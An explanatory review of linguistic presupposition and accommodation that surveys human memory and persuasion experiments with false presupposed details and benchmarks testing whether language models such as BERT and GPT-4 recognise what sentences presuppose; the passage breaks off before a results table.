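# How presupposition framing in training text shapes what language models treat as settled

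## What does it mean for a text to take a claim for granted?

A presupposition is a claim that a sentence takes for granted instead of stating. Someone who says "Sam quit smoking" states that Sam does not smoke now and takes it for granted that Sam smoked before. Philosophers and linguists have discussed presupposition since the late nineteenth century, mostly to explain how sentences get their meaning and how conversations proceed. The subject now also matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn about the world mainly from written text, and writers presuppose much of what they believe. It is an empirical question whether a model learns a claim equally well from a text that presupposes it and from a text that states it, and answering that question requires a clear account of the difference.

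Most cake recipes call for an oven temperature of about 350°F. A writer has several ways to work the false claim that cakes are baked at 450°F into a text, and five of them show the main distinctions.

| Wording | What the writer takes for granted | What the writer puts forward |
|---|---|---|
| "Cakes are baked at 450°F." | Nothing about the temperature | That cakes are baked at 450°F |
| "Most beginners realise that cakes are baked at 450°F." | That cakes are baked at 450°F | That most beginners are aware of it |
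| "The 450°F heat at which cakes are baked browns the crust." | That cakes are baked at a heat of 450°F | That this heat browns the crust |
| "Why are cakes baked at 450°F?" | That cakes are baked at 450°F | A request for the reason |
| "As everyone knows, cakes are baked at 450°F." | Nothing about the temperature | That cakes are baked at 450°F, with a comment that everyone knows it |

When writers assert a claim, they put it forward for the reader to accept or reject. Linguists call the main point of a sentence, the part that a plain "no" would deny, its at-issue content. A word or construction that introduces a presupposition is called a trigger. In the sentence about beginners, the trigger is "realise", a factive verb. Factive verbs normally commit the speaker to the truth of the clause that follows them. Potts (2025), in *Presupposition*, a handout for a Stanford course on meaning, divides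 "Ed realizes that it is Wednesday" into a presupposed part, that it is Wednesday, and an asserted part, that Ed is aware of it. The sentence about beginners divides in the same way. In the sentence about the crust, the trigger is "the", because a description of the form "the so-and-so" presupposes that something fits it. The why-question resembles another of Potts's examples, "Why did you murder Prof. Jones?", where any straightforward answer admits the murder.

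The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many more triggers, including "stop" and "continue", time clauses with "before" or "after", the word "every", and sentences built like "It was Joan who stole the cookies". Most paragraphs of ordinary prose contain at least one trigger.

### Telling presupposed content from asserted content

The standard test places a sentence inside a larger one and checks what survives. The plain statement does badly. "Cakes are not baked at 450°F" rejects the claim, while "Are cakes baked at 450°F?" and "If cakes are baked at 450°F, the crust will set early" leave it open. The sentence about beginners behaves differently:

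- "Most beginners do not realise that cakes are baked at 450°F."
- "Do most beginners realise that cakes are baked at 450°F?"
- "If most beginners realise that cakes are baked at 450°F, the recipe need not mention it."

Someone who writes any of these sentences still treats 450°F as the right temperature, but isn't committed to the original main point, that most beginners are aware of it. Linguists use the term "projection" when an assumption survives in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls projection the hallmark of presupposition and recommends embedding a sentence in several ways, because some inferences survive one kind of embedding but not others. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not.

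Another test is how a hearer can object. Someone who answers the sentence about beginners with "No" or "I doubt it" means that most beginners are unaware of the right temperature. The hearer hasn't challenged 450°F and even seems to accept it. To reject the background, a hearer usually has to interrupt, as Potts notes, with something like "Hey, wait a minute". Fox (2010), in lecture notes for an MIT course, uses this interruption as a test. After "The person who broke the typewriter was Sam", a hearer can reasonably protest at not having known that someone broke the typewriter. It would be odd to protest at not having known that Sam broke anything, since that is what the speaker was telling them. Likewise, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that cakes are baked at 450°F" is a natural reply to the sentence about beginners and the sentence about the crust, but a strange one to someone who has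 just announced the temperature. The why-question can't be answered with "no", and anyone who starts a reply with "because" accepts the claim in its background.

Projection is a strong tendency with exceptions. A writer can cancel a presupposition under a negation by denying it outright: "Beginners don't realise that cakes are baked at 450°F, because they aren't." Without the negation, the same denial produces a contradiction. With "know", the subject of the verb can also matter. In 2008 the American general Dan McNeill said "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive", and added that he did not know whether Omar was dead either, so he was not presupposing that Omar was alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how a hearer can work this out: if speaker and audience already agreed that Omar was alive, the general would know it, and his sentence would be false. Similarly, "I don't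 know that cakes are baked at 450°F" expresses doubt, while "Beginners don't know that cakes are baked at 450°F" passes the error on. A count of trigger words in a body of text would not distinguish the two.

Theorists disagree about where these presuppositions come from. *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?* (von Fintel, 2006) assumes that particular expressions carry them as a fixed part of their meaning. *Preconditions and Projection* (Roberts and Simons, 2023) argues that factive verbs and verbs such as "stop" have no such built-in requirement, and that their detailed meanings, together with general principles of conversation, predict what projects. Both sides accept that the content projects, but they disagree about why.

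### Common ground

Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) gives an account of "taking for granted" that much later work builds on. In this account, presupposing is primarily something people do. A speaker presupposes a claim by treating it, or at least acting as if they treat it, as background shared with the other parties to the conversation. This shared background is the common ground.

It has to be shared openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* illustrates this with two ways of sending an email. If Betty writes to Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, and then sends the same message separately to Barney, both men know about the visit but neither knows that the other does. If she addresses one message to both, the visit is common ground between them. Stalnaker's definition captures the openness with an unending series of conditions. A claim p is common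 ground in a group if

- all members accept p for the purpose of the conversation,
- all believe that all accept p,
- all believe that all believe that all accept p, and so on.

"Accept" is deliberately weaker than "believe". Accepting a claim means treating it as true for some reason, and believing it is only the simplest reason. A debater may grant a point for the sake of argument, and a planner may assume the worst, without believing either.

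Set theory makes the contrast with assertion exact. Let C, the context set, contain every possible situation compatible with the common ground. An assertion of p is a proposal to remove the situations in which p is false, which would shrink C to C ∩ p. A presupposition of p requires that p already hold in every situation in C, so that C ⊆ p. The plain statement about cakes, if the audience accepts it, removes the situations in which bakers use 350°F. The sentence about beginners works properly only if those situations are already gone, and it removes the situations in which most beginners are unaware of the temperature.

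### How a reader comes to accept what nobody stated

On this definition, speakers should presuppose only what their audience already accepts, but they constantly presuppose more. A colleague can say "I have to pick up my sister at the airport" without first establishing that she has a sister, and nobody minds. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, called the process that supplies the missing presupposition accommodation. He compared a conversation to a baseball game, in which the score at each moment determines what counts as correct play. A batter who walks to first base after only three balls has played incorrectly, and his walking does not turn three balls into four. In a conversation, however, the score tends to change so that whatever people say counts as correct. If someone says something that requires a presupposition not yet in place, then "straightway that presupposition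 springs into existence", within certain limits and provided that nobody objects.

Lewis offered this as a rule, while Stalnaker derives it from ordinary reasoning about other people's beliefs, with the sister as his example. Once Alice mentions her sister, both she and Bob can see that Alice treats the sister's existence as shared information. Bob assumes that Alice knows whether she has a sister, so he comes to believe that she does, and Alice's assumption that they share the information becomes correct. The same reasoning can be applied to a written text and a reader with no prior view about ovens.

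1. The reader meets the sentence "Most beginners realise that cakes are baked at 450°F".
2. The reader knows English, and therefore knows that people normally use "realise" in this way only if they regard the clause after it as settled.
3. The reader infers that the writer regards 450°F as settled and expects the reader to do the same.
4. The reader supposes that someone who writes about baking knows the usual temperature, and sees no reason to suspect a lie.
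5. The reader adds 450°F to the background, and only then considers the main point about beginners.

The writer never directly claimed that the oven should be at 450°F, and the reader judged only whether the writer was reliable. A reader who rejects the main point, and thinks that most beginners have no idea how hot an oven should be, has still accepted 450°F as the right temperature. Similarly, if Bob tells Alice that her sister could take a bus, he disputes her excuse but leaves the claim that she has a sister in the common ground.

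Some critics thought accommodation made the theory too easy to defend. Gerald Gazdar, whom Stalnaker quotes, complained that it left no room for counterexamples, since any presupposition missing from the common ground could simply be added. Von Fintel replies that the common ground doesn't have to contain the presupposition until the hearer adds the asserted content, which happens after the utterance. A speaker may therefore rely on an adjustment that the utterance itself prompts. The word "I" depends on the utterance in a similar way, since it refers to no one until somebody speaks, and nobody finds that suspicious.

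The process has limits. According to von Fintel, it tends to succeed when hearers have no opinion on the matter and trust the speaker to know, or when they may have doubts but the matter is irrelevant to their concerns and they prefer a smooth conversation to an argument. Surprising content from an untrusted source meets neither condition. Potts contrasts "My dog is energetic", which any hearer will let pass, with "My giraffe ate my homework". Whether a sentence passes can also depend on the reader. A novice will accept a presupposed 450°F that a pastry chef will question. The importance of the news matters too. Stalnaker borrows from von Fintel the case of a daughter who tells her father that she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle next week. The father has no grounds to doubt the engagement, but he might reasonably have expected to be told about it as news and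 to have a chance to comment.

Lewis's rule applies only if nobody objects, and print removes that safeguard because a reader cannot interrupt the author. Someone who doubts a cookbook can stop believing it, but the rest of the book is still written as if every reader had agreed.

A listener can accommodate a presupposition without believing it. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice says at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher, but Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier. The drink does not matter to the conversation, so Bob does not correct her and accepts as common ground that it is a martini, while still believing that it is Perrier. Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2025), in *Presupposition*, used false sentences about a short cartoon to test whether people keep such assumptions separate from their lasting beliefs.

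### Appositives and consensus markers

Other constructions also convey a claim without making it the main point of the sentence. An appositive is a phrase or clause set off by commas that adds something about what precedes it: "Cakes, which are baked at 450°F, need a heavy tin." The added claim passes the projection tests. For example, "Cakes, which are baked at 450°F, do not need a heavy tin" still implies that cakes are baked at 450°F. For this reason, Potts warns that the tests, strictly speaking, can only rule out a presupposition. A claim that fails to project is probably not a presupposition, but a claim that projects may be something else.

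Presuppositions can repeat what the text has already said more easily than appositives can. A writer can state a claim and then presuppose it without awkwardness, as in "Cakes are baked at 450°F, and most beginners realise that cakes are baked at 450°F." It is much odder to repeat the claim in an appositive, as in "Cakes are baked at 450°F. Cakes, which are baked at 450°F, need a heavy tin." An appositive normally supplies new information in passing, whereas a writer who presupposes a claim treats it as already known. Von Fintel also points out that a presupposition can vary with a word like "no", as in "No linguistics student regrets that he dropped the semantics course", where "he" stands for each student in turn. An appositive cannot, so "No linguistics student, who likes his major, dropped the semantics course" is ungrammatical in the intended sense. He uses the contrast against Barbara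 Abbott's proposal that presuppositions in general are further information that a sentence conveys without emphasis and that places no condition on the common ground. He concedes that her proposal may well be right for appositives, but doubts that it can explain how presuppositions behave inside larger sentences.

Consensus markers are phrases such as "of course" and "as everyone knows", which present a claim as generally accepted. Like presupposition triggers, they tell the reader that there is nothing to discuss, but they usually leave the claim in the main clause, where the writer asserts it. A reader can therefore reply "No, they aren't" to "As everyone knows, cakes are baked at 450°F" and be disputing the temperature. The claim also does not survive negation, since "Of course cakes are not baked at 450°F" denies it. The marker adds a second claim, that the first is familiar or unsurprising,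 and a reader can dispute either one. By contrast, "Everyone knows that cakes are baked at 450°F" presupposes the temperature, because the verb "know" governs the clause that states it. The negated version, "Not everyone knows that cakes are baked at 450°F", still presupposes it.

Speakers also use these markers for claims that their audience has probably never heard. A Sky News presenter who told viewers that "Mrs. Blair is, of course, a true Liverpudlian" cannot have expected all of them to know it. The presenter said "of course" partly to avoid suggesting that they were ignorant. Such markers are therefore weak evidence that a claim is common knowledge. They may discourage scrutiny by implying that everyone agrees, or invite it by drawing attention to a claim that a true presupposition trigger would have kept in the background. Results about one construction may therefore not hold for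 the other.

### How a language model learns from text

A human reader who accommodates a claim reasons about what the writer must think, but the procedure that trains a language model has no explicit step of that kind. A language model is a function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After "Cakes are baked at", a model might give "350" a probability of 0.6 and "450" a probability of 0.02. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. Many current models have billions of them.

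Training runs the model over existing text and compares its probabilities with the words that actually come next. The loss measures the error. For a single word it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct word, and for a text of T words it is the average:

L = −(1/T) × [ln p(word 1) + ln p(word 2) + … + ln p(word T)],

with each probability conditional on all the words before it. If the text says "450" and the model gave it 0.02, the loss for that word is about 3.9; at a probability of 0.6 it would be about 0.5, and at certainty zero. An algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, then changes each weight slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. The change makes "450" more probable at that point in the text. Because the same weights produce the model's predictions everywhere, it can also make "450" more probable in other sentences about cakes, including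 sentences that the model has never met. The formula contains no term for whether a word belongs to an assertion or a presupposition, although the surrounding words can still affect what the model learns.

Developers first pretrain a model by running this procedure for a long time on a very large and varied collection of text. Finetuning then trains the model further on a chosen, usually much smaller, set of texts. Companies use it to turn models that predict arbitrary text into assistants that answer questions. Researchers can also finetune a model on documents that treat 450°F as the correct temperature, then test whether its answers about baking have changed.

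A model can also pick up a claim without training, from its context, which is the text it is given when it produces an answer. If a user writes "Since cakes are baked at 450°F, how long should mine stay in the oven?", the prompt influences the whole reply but doesn't change the model's weights. The influence ends with the conversation unless the system stores the text and supplies it again later. A change to the weights lasts, and can affect replies to users who have never mentioned the claim.

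The two routes are easy to confuse because they can produce the same reply. A model that gives a baking time for 450°F may have learned the wrong temperature in training, or it may have learned the right one and be going along with the user, much as Bob goes along with the martini. To help tell the two cases apart, one can start a new conversation with the same model and ask what temperature cakes are baked at, without mentioning a temperature in the prompt.

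## Do people take in presupposed claims more readily than asserted ones?

Since the 1970s, psychologists and linguists have tested whether people check a claim less carefully when a sentence takes it for granted than when the sentence states it. Several experiments suggest that they do, at least when the claim is false and they could have noticed. It is less clear whether people also believe presupposed claims more firmly than stated ones. The best-known experiments did not compare the two, and later ones that did have produced mixed results.

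### Leading questions about films

Much of this research goes back to the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes an experiment she ran with Zanni. In it, 100 students watched a short film of a car accident and then answered 22 questions. In six of the questions, half the students read "a", as in "Did you see a broken headlight?", and the other half read "the". Students who read "the" were more likely to report seeing the object, whether or not it had appeared in the film.

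That result concerns the answer to the loaded question itself. Loftus ran four more experiments, with 490 students in total, to test whether such a question also affects what people remember later. Each student watched a film, answered questions about it, and later answered a plain question about the critical detail. In one experiment, 150 students saw a car run a stop sign. Of the students who first estimated the car's speed "when it ran the stop sign", 53% later said they had seen the sign, compared with 35% of those who estimated its speed "when it turned right". The film did contain a stop sign, so the question may only have refreshed a real memory.

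Loftus therefore turned to false presuppositions. She asked 75 students how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn while traveling along the country road", and asked another 75 the same question without mentioning the barn. The film contained no barn. A week later, 13 students in the first group (17.3%) said they had seen one, compared with 2 in the second (2.7%).

Another experiment suggests that students were not just repeating words from the questionnaire. Forty students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class, then answered a question about the leader of either "the four demonstrators" or "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, students asked about four recalled an average of 6.40 demonstrators, and students asked about twelve recalled 8.85. Only 10% of each group gave the exact number from their question, and the difference between the groups remained significant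 when Loftus left those students out.

In the last experiment, Loftus checked whether mentioning an object was enough to mislead people. Three groups of 50 students watched a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. One group then answered direct questions about five things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another group answered questions that presupposed them, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" The control group answered neither kind. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions, and the following percentages said "yes":

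| Absent from the film | Control group | Direct question a week earlier | False presupposition a week earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6 | 12 | 26 |
| Truck at the beginning | 0 | 8 | 22 |
| Centre line on the country road | 8 | 14 | 26 |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26 | 36 | 54 |
| Barn | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Average | 8.4 | 15.6 | 29.2 |

The presupposing questions misled significantly more students than the direct ones, while the difference between the direct questions and no question was not significant. In Loftus's account, people add the presupposed object to their mental picture of the scene in order to answer, and later remember that picture. Still, more than four in five of the students who had read about the barn said they had not seen it.

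These figures do not compare presupposition with assertion. "Did you see a school bus?" leaves open whether there was a bus, and nobody told the students that there was one. Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues raise two further objections. The presupposing question is about the children, while the direct question is about the bus, and people may find it easier to spot a mistake about the thing they are considering. The direct-question group also answered the same questions twice, so someone who had said "no" the first time could repeat that answer.

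In a well-known 1981 experiment, Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each type Moses took on the Ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the Ark was Noah's. This shows that people easily overlook an error in the background of a question, but the experiment has a similar limitation, because it had no version that stated the error outright.

### The same error, presupposed and asserted

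To make a closer comparison, Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues tested 86 Italian adults with a cartoon about a cat in a bathroom. After watching it, participants heard 20 recorded sentences and marked each as true, false or "I don't know". The researchers used six of these sentences to test the effect of wording, and each of the six contained an error about the cartoon. The cartoon contained no combs, for example, and each participant heard one of three sentences about them (capitals mark the stress):

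- "The CAT did not like the combs" presupposes the combs and keeps them in the background.
- "The cat did not like the COMBS" also presupposes the combs but draws attention to them.
- "There were COMBS, and the cat didn't like THEM" asserts that there were combs.

Three of the six test sentences used descriptions with "the", like these. The other three used time clauses, as in "When the cat scratches its nose, the master is singing in the shower". The asserted version of that sentence was "The cat scratches its nose, and the master is singing in the shower".

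The researchers gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. With descriptions, participants scored 0.33 points lower on average when the error was in the background than when the speaker asserted it, and 0.31 lower when it was presupposed but stressed. The researchers found no reliable sign that time clauses worked differently. However, "The cat did not like the combs" is arguably odd, rather than false, if there were no combs. The philosopher P. F. Strawson made a similar point about "The king of France is bald". A participant who noticed the problem might therefore have chosen "I don't know" and scored 0 instead of 1.

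The second session, a week later, avoids this complication because everyone judged the same asserted sentences, such as "There were combs". Participants who had heard an error in a time clause scored 0.24 points lower than those who had heard it asserted, or 0.22 lower if the speaker had stressed it, and both differences were statistically significant. With descriptions, the difference was 0.18 for background errors, which was not significant, and only 0.02 for stressed ones. The asserted errors misled people too. Participants who had heard that there were combs averaged about −0.14 when they judged the claim again, so they accepted it more often than they rejected it.

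The researchers suggest from this pattern that accommodation involves two processes: accepting a claim for the sake of the conversation, and adding it to one's lasting beliefs. Stressing a simple description might prevent only the second. They call this interpretation speculative, and the evidence for it is thin, because the direct comparison between stressed and background descriptions a week later found no significant difference and each participant had judged only one false sentence of each type.

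The effect may depend more on what the conversation is about than on triggers. In *At-Issueness in Misinformation Detection* (2026), 400 people read a short crime report and judged whether an informant had answered a policeman's questions truthfully. The researchers varied the policeman's question so that a false detail in the answer was either the point at issue or incidental. Participants caught far fewer of the incidental false details, and took longer to catch the ones they did. This fits the objection that Loftus's questions about the children drew attention away from the bus.

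### Claims that readers cannot check

People in the film and crime-report experiments could compare the sentence with evidence they had already seen. Someone reading about an unfamiliar subject usually can't. Peters, Çapar and colleagues (2025), in *The weight of words*, studied a situation closer to ordinary reading. They gave 200 people short texts on five topics, including the Nazca lines, giant drawings in the Peruvian desert. The text either stated that the lines had served as a solar calendar or presupposed it, for instance by mentioning that many people "are still not aware" of this. Participants then rated the claim on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

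Presupposing a claim did not make it more credible. Claims presupposed by factive expressions such as "know" and "be aware" were rated 1.4 points higher than plain statements, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 points lower to 7.3 points higher. The data were about three times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one. The same was true of sentences of the form "If the Nazca lines had not served as a solar calendar, …". Claims presupposed by "again" and "anymore" were rated about 12 points lower than plain statements, with very strong evidence for a difference. Those presupposed by verbs such as "continue" were rated about 6 points lower, with only weak evidence for a difference. In the example text, "again", "anymore" and "continue" all appeared in negative sentences, for example that the lines did not serve as a solar calendar anymore. Some readers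 may have taken these as denials that the lines had ever been a calendar.

Memory experiments have also produced a null result. In *Common Ground updates do not depend on how information is conveyed*, Miller and Kissine put details into a short story in five ways, such as asserting that there were clothes on the back seat of a car or presupposing it with "the bundle of clothes in the back seat". In three experiments, people later recognised the information about equally well in every form. A control sentence with similar wording ruled out the possibility that they were only recognising words. They also rarely remembered the exact sentences, so they had probably absorbed the information while reading instead of working it out during the test. However, readers have little reason to doubt such details in a story, so the experiments test whether people take in information, not whether presupposition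 makes them more likely to accept a doubtful claim.

Advertisers and politicians often rely on presuppositions, and many writers on rhetoric regard them as especially persuasive. Thoma, Becker and Kißler (2023), in *Presuppositions are more persuasive than assertions if addressees accommodate them*, tested this in three experiments with German speakers. Participants read two-sentence texts and rated each on four seven-point scales, including trustworthiness and relevance. The first sentence either supported the presupposition in the second or gave only neutral background. The table shows how much more persuasive participants found the version with the presupposition trigger than the version without it.

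| Trigger | Type of text | Participants | After a neutral sentence | After a supporting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "too" | Environmental advertisements | 124 | +0.23 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| "again" | Medicine advertisements | 83 | +0.33 | −0.26 |
| Factive verbs | Political statements | 76 | +0.59 | +0.05 (not significant) |

The triggers "too" and "again" helped only when readers had to supply the presupposition themselves. They gave no significant advantage on average across both kinds of context. The researchers had also expected a larger advantage among readers who cared about the issue, but found no consistent evidence of one.

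The versions without triggers were not always equivalent assertions, which makes the gains hard to interpret. The version of "Replace shampoo bottles" with "too" adds the suggestion that other people are already doing so. In the political statements, members of parliament either "reveal" or "claim" that women earn less than men in the same jobs. "Claim" can suggest that the writer has doubts, so part of the difference may come from the weakness of that version. Thoma and colleagues point out that they measured how persuasive people thought the messages were, not whether anyone changed their mind.

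### Reading effort and brain responses

People don't seem to simply skim over presuppositions. They read presupposed information quickly when the context already supports it, but new presuppositions slow them down. In the political experiment, participants spent an average of 3.8 seconds on sentences with factive verbs after a neutral sentence and 2.6 seconds after a supporting one.

Recordings of electrical activity at the scalp show a similar increase in effort. Researchers often measure the N400, a change in voltage about 400 milliseconds after a word that tends to be larger when the word is harder to fit into its context. *Presupposition of new information as a pragmatic garden path* (Masia, Canal and colleagues, 2017) found that new information took more processing when a text presupposed it than when it asserted it. The paper compares this to being led down a garden path, because the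 wording leads people to expect information they already have. *N400 and P600 modulation in presupposition accommodation* (Domaneschi, Canal and colleagues, 2017) found that the timing of this effort depends on which expression triggers the presupposition. More of it comes early for descriptions with "the", when people search for something already mentioned, and later for verbs such as "stop", when they update their mental picture of the situation.

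In *N400 signatures of presupposition and assertion correlate with pragmatic mismatches*, Lombardi Vallauri, Giunta and colleagues (2025) asked whether the N400 reflects how critically people evaluate information or how well the wording matches what they already know. Their results favoured the second explanation, because the N400 was larger both when a text presupposed something new and when it asserted something already known. A larger N400 therefore cannot show whether someone accepted a claim.

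Edoardo Lombardi Vallauri, who worked on several of these studies, has proposed that accommodating a new presupposition may use up attention that people would otherwise use to evaluate it, which would explain how extra effort can go with weaker scrutiny. The crime-report study only partly supports this. Its 200 non-native speakers, who presumably worked harder at the language, were slightly better than native speakers at catching false details. Those with the weakest command of the language showed no significant difference between central and incidental details, though the researchers added this analysis afterwards.

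### Why a presupposed claim might escape scrutiny

Researchers usually give three reasons why presupposed content might escape scrutiny: it is not the topic, it is awkward to deny, and it suggests that other people already accept it. The crime-report study most directly supports the first reason.

Objecting to a presupposition is awkward because it disrupts the conversation. The linguist Oswald Ducrot wrote that a conversation can continue only if its presuppositions are accepted. According to Marina Sbisà, a philosopher of language, a listener who refuses to accept one undermines the speaker's standing in the conversation. But participants in most of these experiments answered on a form and had nobody to offend. If the awkwardness of objecting explains their behaviour, it must work through habit. Lombardi Vallauri suggests that people so rarely challenge presuppositions aloud that they stop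 questioning them privately as well.

Experiments have tested less directly whether presuppositions persuade by suggesting that others already agree. Sbisà argues that presuppositions present themselves as "assumptions which ought to be shared", which could put pressure on a reader to agree. The Nazca experiment found no such benefit for factive expressions, but the test was confounded because a sentence about people being unaware of a fact treats the fact as settled while also implying that it is not common knowledge.

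Wording also has a limited effect on what readers accept. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, because they depend heavily on what others tell them, and communication would not remain worthwhile if they had no protection against mistakes and lies. On this view, a presupposition may reduce readers' vigilance without eliminating it. Readers do resist implausible presuppositions. In reading tasks with "the" and "too", people judge that sentences presupposing something implausible make less sense than comparable sentences that convey the same thing without presupposing it. The difference disappears when the content is plausible. In the Nazca experiment, people who knew about a topic were also less likely to accept false claims about it, whether the text asserted or presupposed them.

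### From human readers to word prediction

The human evidence indicates that people who could catch an error often miss it when it is not the main point, and that some of these errors affect what they remember a week later. It does not show that people generally find presupposed claims more believable than stated ones.

Even the narrower effect may not appear when a language model learns from text. People have limited attention and direct much of it to the main point, whereas the training loss is calculated the same way for the main point and the background. A model in pretraining also has no conversation to keep going, no speaker to offend and no memory of a film to compare with the sentence, although it may have learned from other texts that contradict the sentence. The effect could even be stronger in models than in people, because writers usually presuppose things that are widely accepted,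 and a model might learn to treat the clause after "realise" as especially reliable. Experiments such as those in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) test how models respond to a false presupposition in a prompt, which is a separate question from how they learn from one in training.

Word order also makes a difference, because a model predicts each word only from the words before it. In "Most beginners realise that cakes are baked at 450°F", the model predicts "450" after "cakes are baked at", just as in the plain statement. In "The 450°F heat at which cakes are baked browns the crust", it predicts "450" before the text has mentioned cakes, and then predicts "cakes" from the temperature. Both sentences presuppose the same claim, but only the first directly trains the model to answer "What temperature are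 cakes baked at?"

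## Do language models recognise what a sentence presupposes?

Word order alone could make a language model learn a presupposed claim differently from an asserted one. But to treat presupposed claims as more settled, a model has to be able to recognise them. A person who fully understands "Most beginners realise that cakes are baked at 450°F" can infer that the writer thinks 450°F is the right temperature, notice that the sentence is mainly about beginners, and judge that the temperature is wrong. A model might draw the inference without recognising that the claim is not the sentence's main point, or do both without comparing the claim with what it learned elsewhere. Most published tests check whether models draw the inference.

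### The inference task

Researchers usually test this with natural language inference. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels: "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. Given the premise "Did Jo's cat go?", the hypothesis "Jo has a cat" should get the label "entailment", because the question assumes that the cat exists. The control hypothesis, "Jo's cat went", should get "neutral", because the question leaves open whether the cat went. A model that only checks whether the two sentences share words might label the first hypothesis correctly, but it would fail the control.

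In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, an early language model, and two simpler systems on IMPPRES, a set of more than 25,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. They had trained all three on MultiNLI, a general collection of inference pairs. BERT always recognised the presuppositions of "only" and of possessives such as "Jo's cat", but it almost never concluded from "Both flowers that bloomed died" that exactly two flowers had bloomed. Where BERT recognised a presupposition in a plain sentence and passed the matching control, it also recognised that presupposition at least 80% of the time in negative sentences, questions and conditionals.

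BERT probably didn't learn to recognise presuppositions from MultiNLI. Three experts examined 200 of its sentence pairs and found only one clear example of the kinds of presupposition tested. Jeretič and colleagues suggest that the ability came from pretraining, in which BERT learned to fill in missing words in ordinary text. The ability may be shallow, though. The simplest system in the study ignored word order and still did well on embedded presuppositions, perhaps because spotting a trigger anywhere in the sentence is usually enough.

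In *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) used 1,279 passages from real American texts instead of templates. They wrote a version of each with the opposite polarity, usually by adding "not", and had people rate how likely the presupposed claim was to be true. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two successors of BERT, gave the right label about 90% of the time where the claim still followed after negation. Where people judged that negation cancelled the inference, the models labelled only 32% of the negated sentences correctly. Many of these cases involved verbs such as "say" and "think", which do not normally presuppose the clause that follows them.

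People's judgements also vary more than the textbook rules suggest. *PROPRES* (Asami and Sugawara, 2023) combines six types of trigger with negation, questions, conditionals and "might" in a set of 12,000 sentence pairs. Depending on the combination, between 55% and almost 100% of human answers treated the presupposition as surviving. For sentences like "The man did not hurt others seriously", 58% of human answers accepted that the man had hurt others, compared with 8.5% of DeBERTa's. DeBERTa also failed some of the controls. For pairs such as "Did the boy cut the tree again?" and "The boy did not cut the tree again", it labelled the two as contradictory 97% of the time, apparently because of the word "not".

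The first chatbots had trouble with a more basic distinction, between expressions that presuppose the clause after them and expressions that leave its truth open. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 by placing the same statements under 23 presupposition triggers and 23 non-factive expressions. "She realized that a balloon hit a light post" implies that something hit the post, but "I suspect a balloon hit a light post" does not. On a set of inferences as simple as this one, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered "entailment" 100% of the time under the triggers, which was correct, and 97% of the time under the non-factives, which was wrong. It did better on another set, where it answered "entailment" 71% of the time under triggers and 44% under non-factives, but humans gave that answer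 97% and 1% of the time.

Triggers also made GPT-4 more likely to accept claims that the sentence had hedged. "The owner was aware that these persons were allegedly inhabiting the home" presupposes only that someone alleged they were living there. But GPT-4 concluded that the hedged claim was true in 70% of such sentences, compared with 61% of hedged sentences without a trigger. People almost never made this mistake.

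### Presuppositions inside conditionals

Two studies from 2026 use harder sentences, whose presuppositions linguists disagree about. Several standard theories predict that "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" presupposes only that Theo has a wife if he hates sonnets. But people usually conclude that he has a wife whether or not he hates sonnets. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem.

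In *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) expanded 900 sentence pairs into about 8,500 to test whether models follow the human reading or the theoretical one. They tested RoBERTa, DeBERTa and the one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. On the original pairs, RoBERTa and DeBERTa always matched the human reading and never the theoretical one. But the human label was "entailment" for all 900 pairs, so a program that always answered "entailment" would have scored the same.

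The models correctly answered "neutral" for only 24–52% of the pairs with altered trigger phrases. For example, "If Matt is a scuba diver, John's friend will bring her wetsuit" does not suggest that Matt has a wetsuit. Finetuning on examples of conditionals did not solve the problem. Afterwards, all four models scored below 4% on the altered sentences with "again". They labelled a sentence about never watching *Titanic* again, for instance, as implying that the person had seen *Star Wars*.

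The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to a model's answer. On another part of the data, RoBERTa relied heavily on the trigger words and DeBERTa hardly used them, yet both were right about 99% of the time. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model used the trigger words.

In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, some of the same researchers (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked 120 people and four models to rate, from 0 to 7, how likely a presupposed claim was to be true. The 90 sentences differed in how strongly the if-clause supported the claim. For example, being a scuba diver makes someone more likely to own a wetsuit, but liking coffee doesn't. In half of the experiment, the researchers added a short detail about the person, such as that they were from Toronto. The table gives the models' average ratings in that half. The correlation shows how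 closely each model's ranking of the sentences matched people's, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

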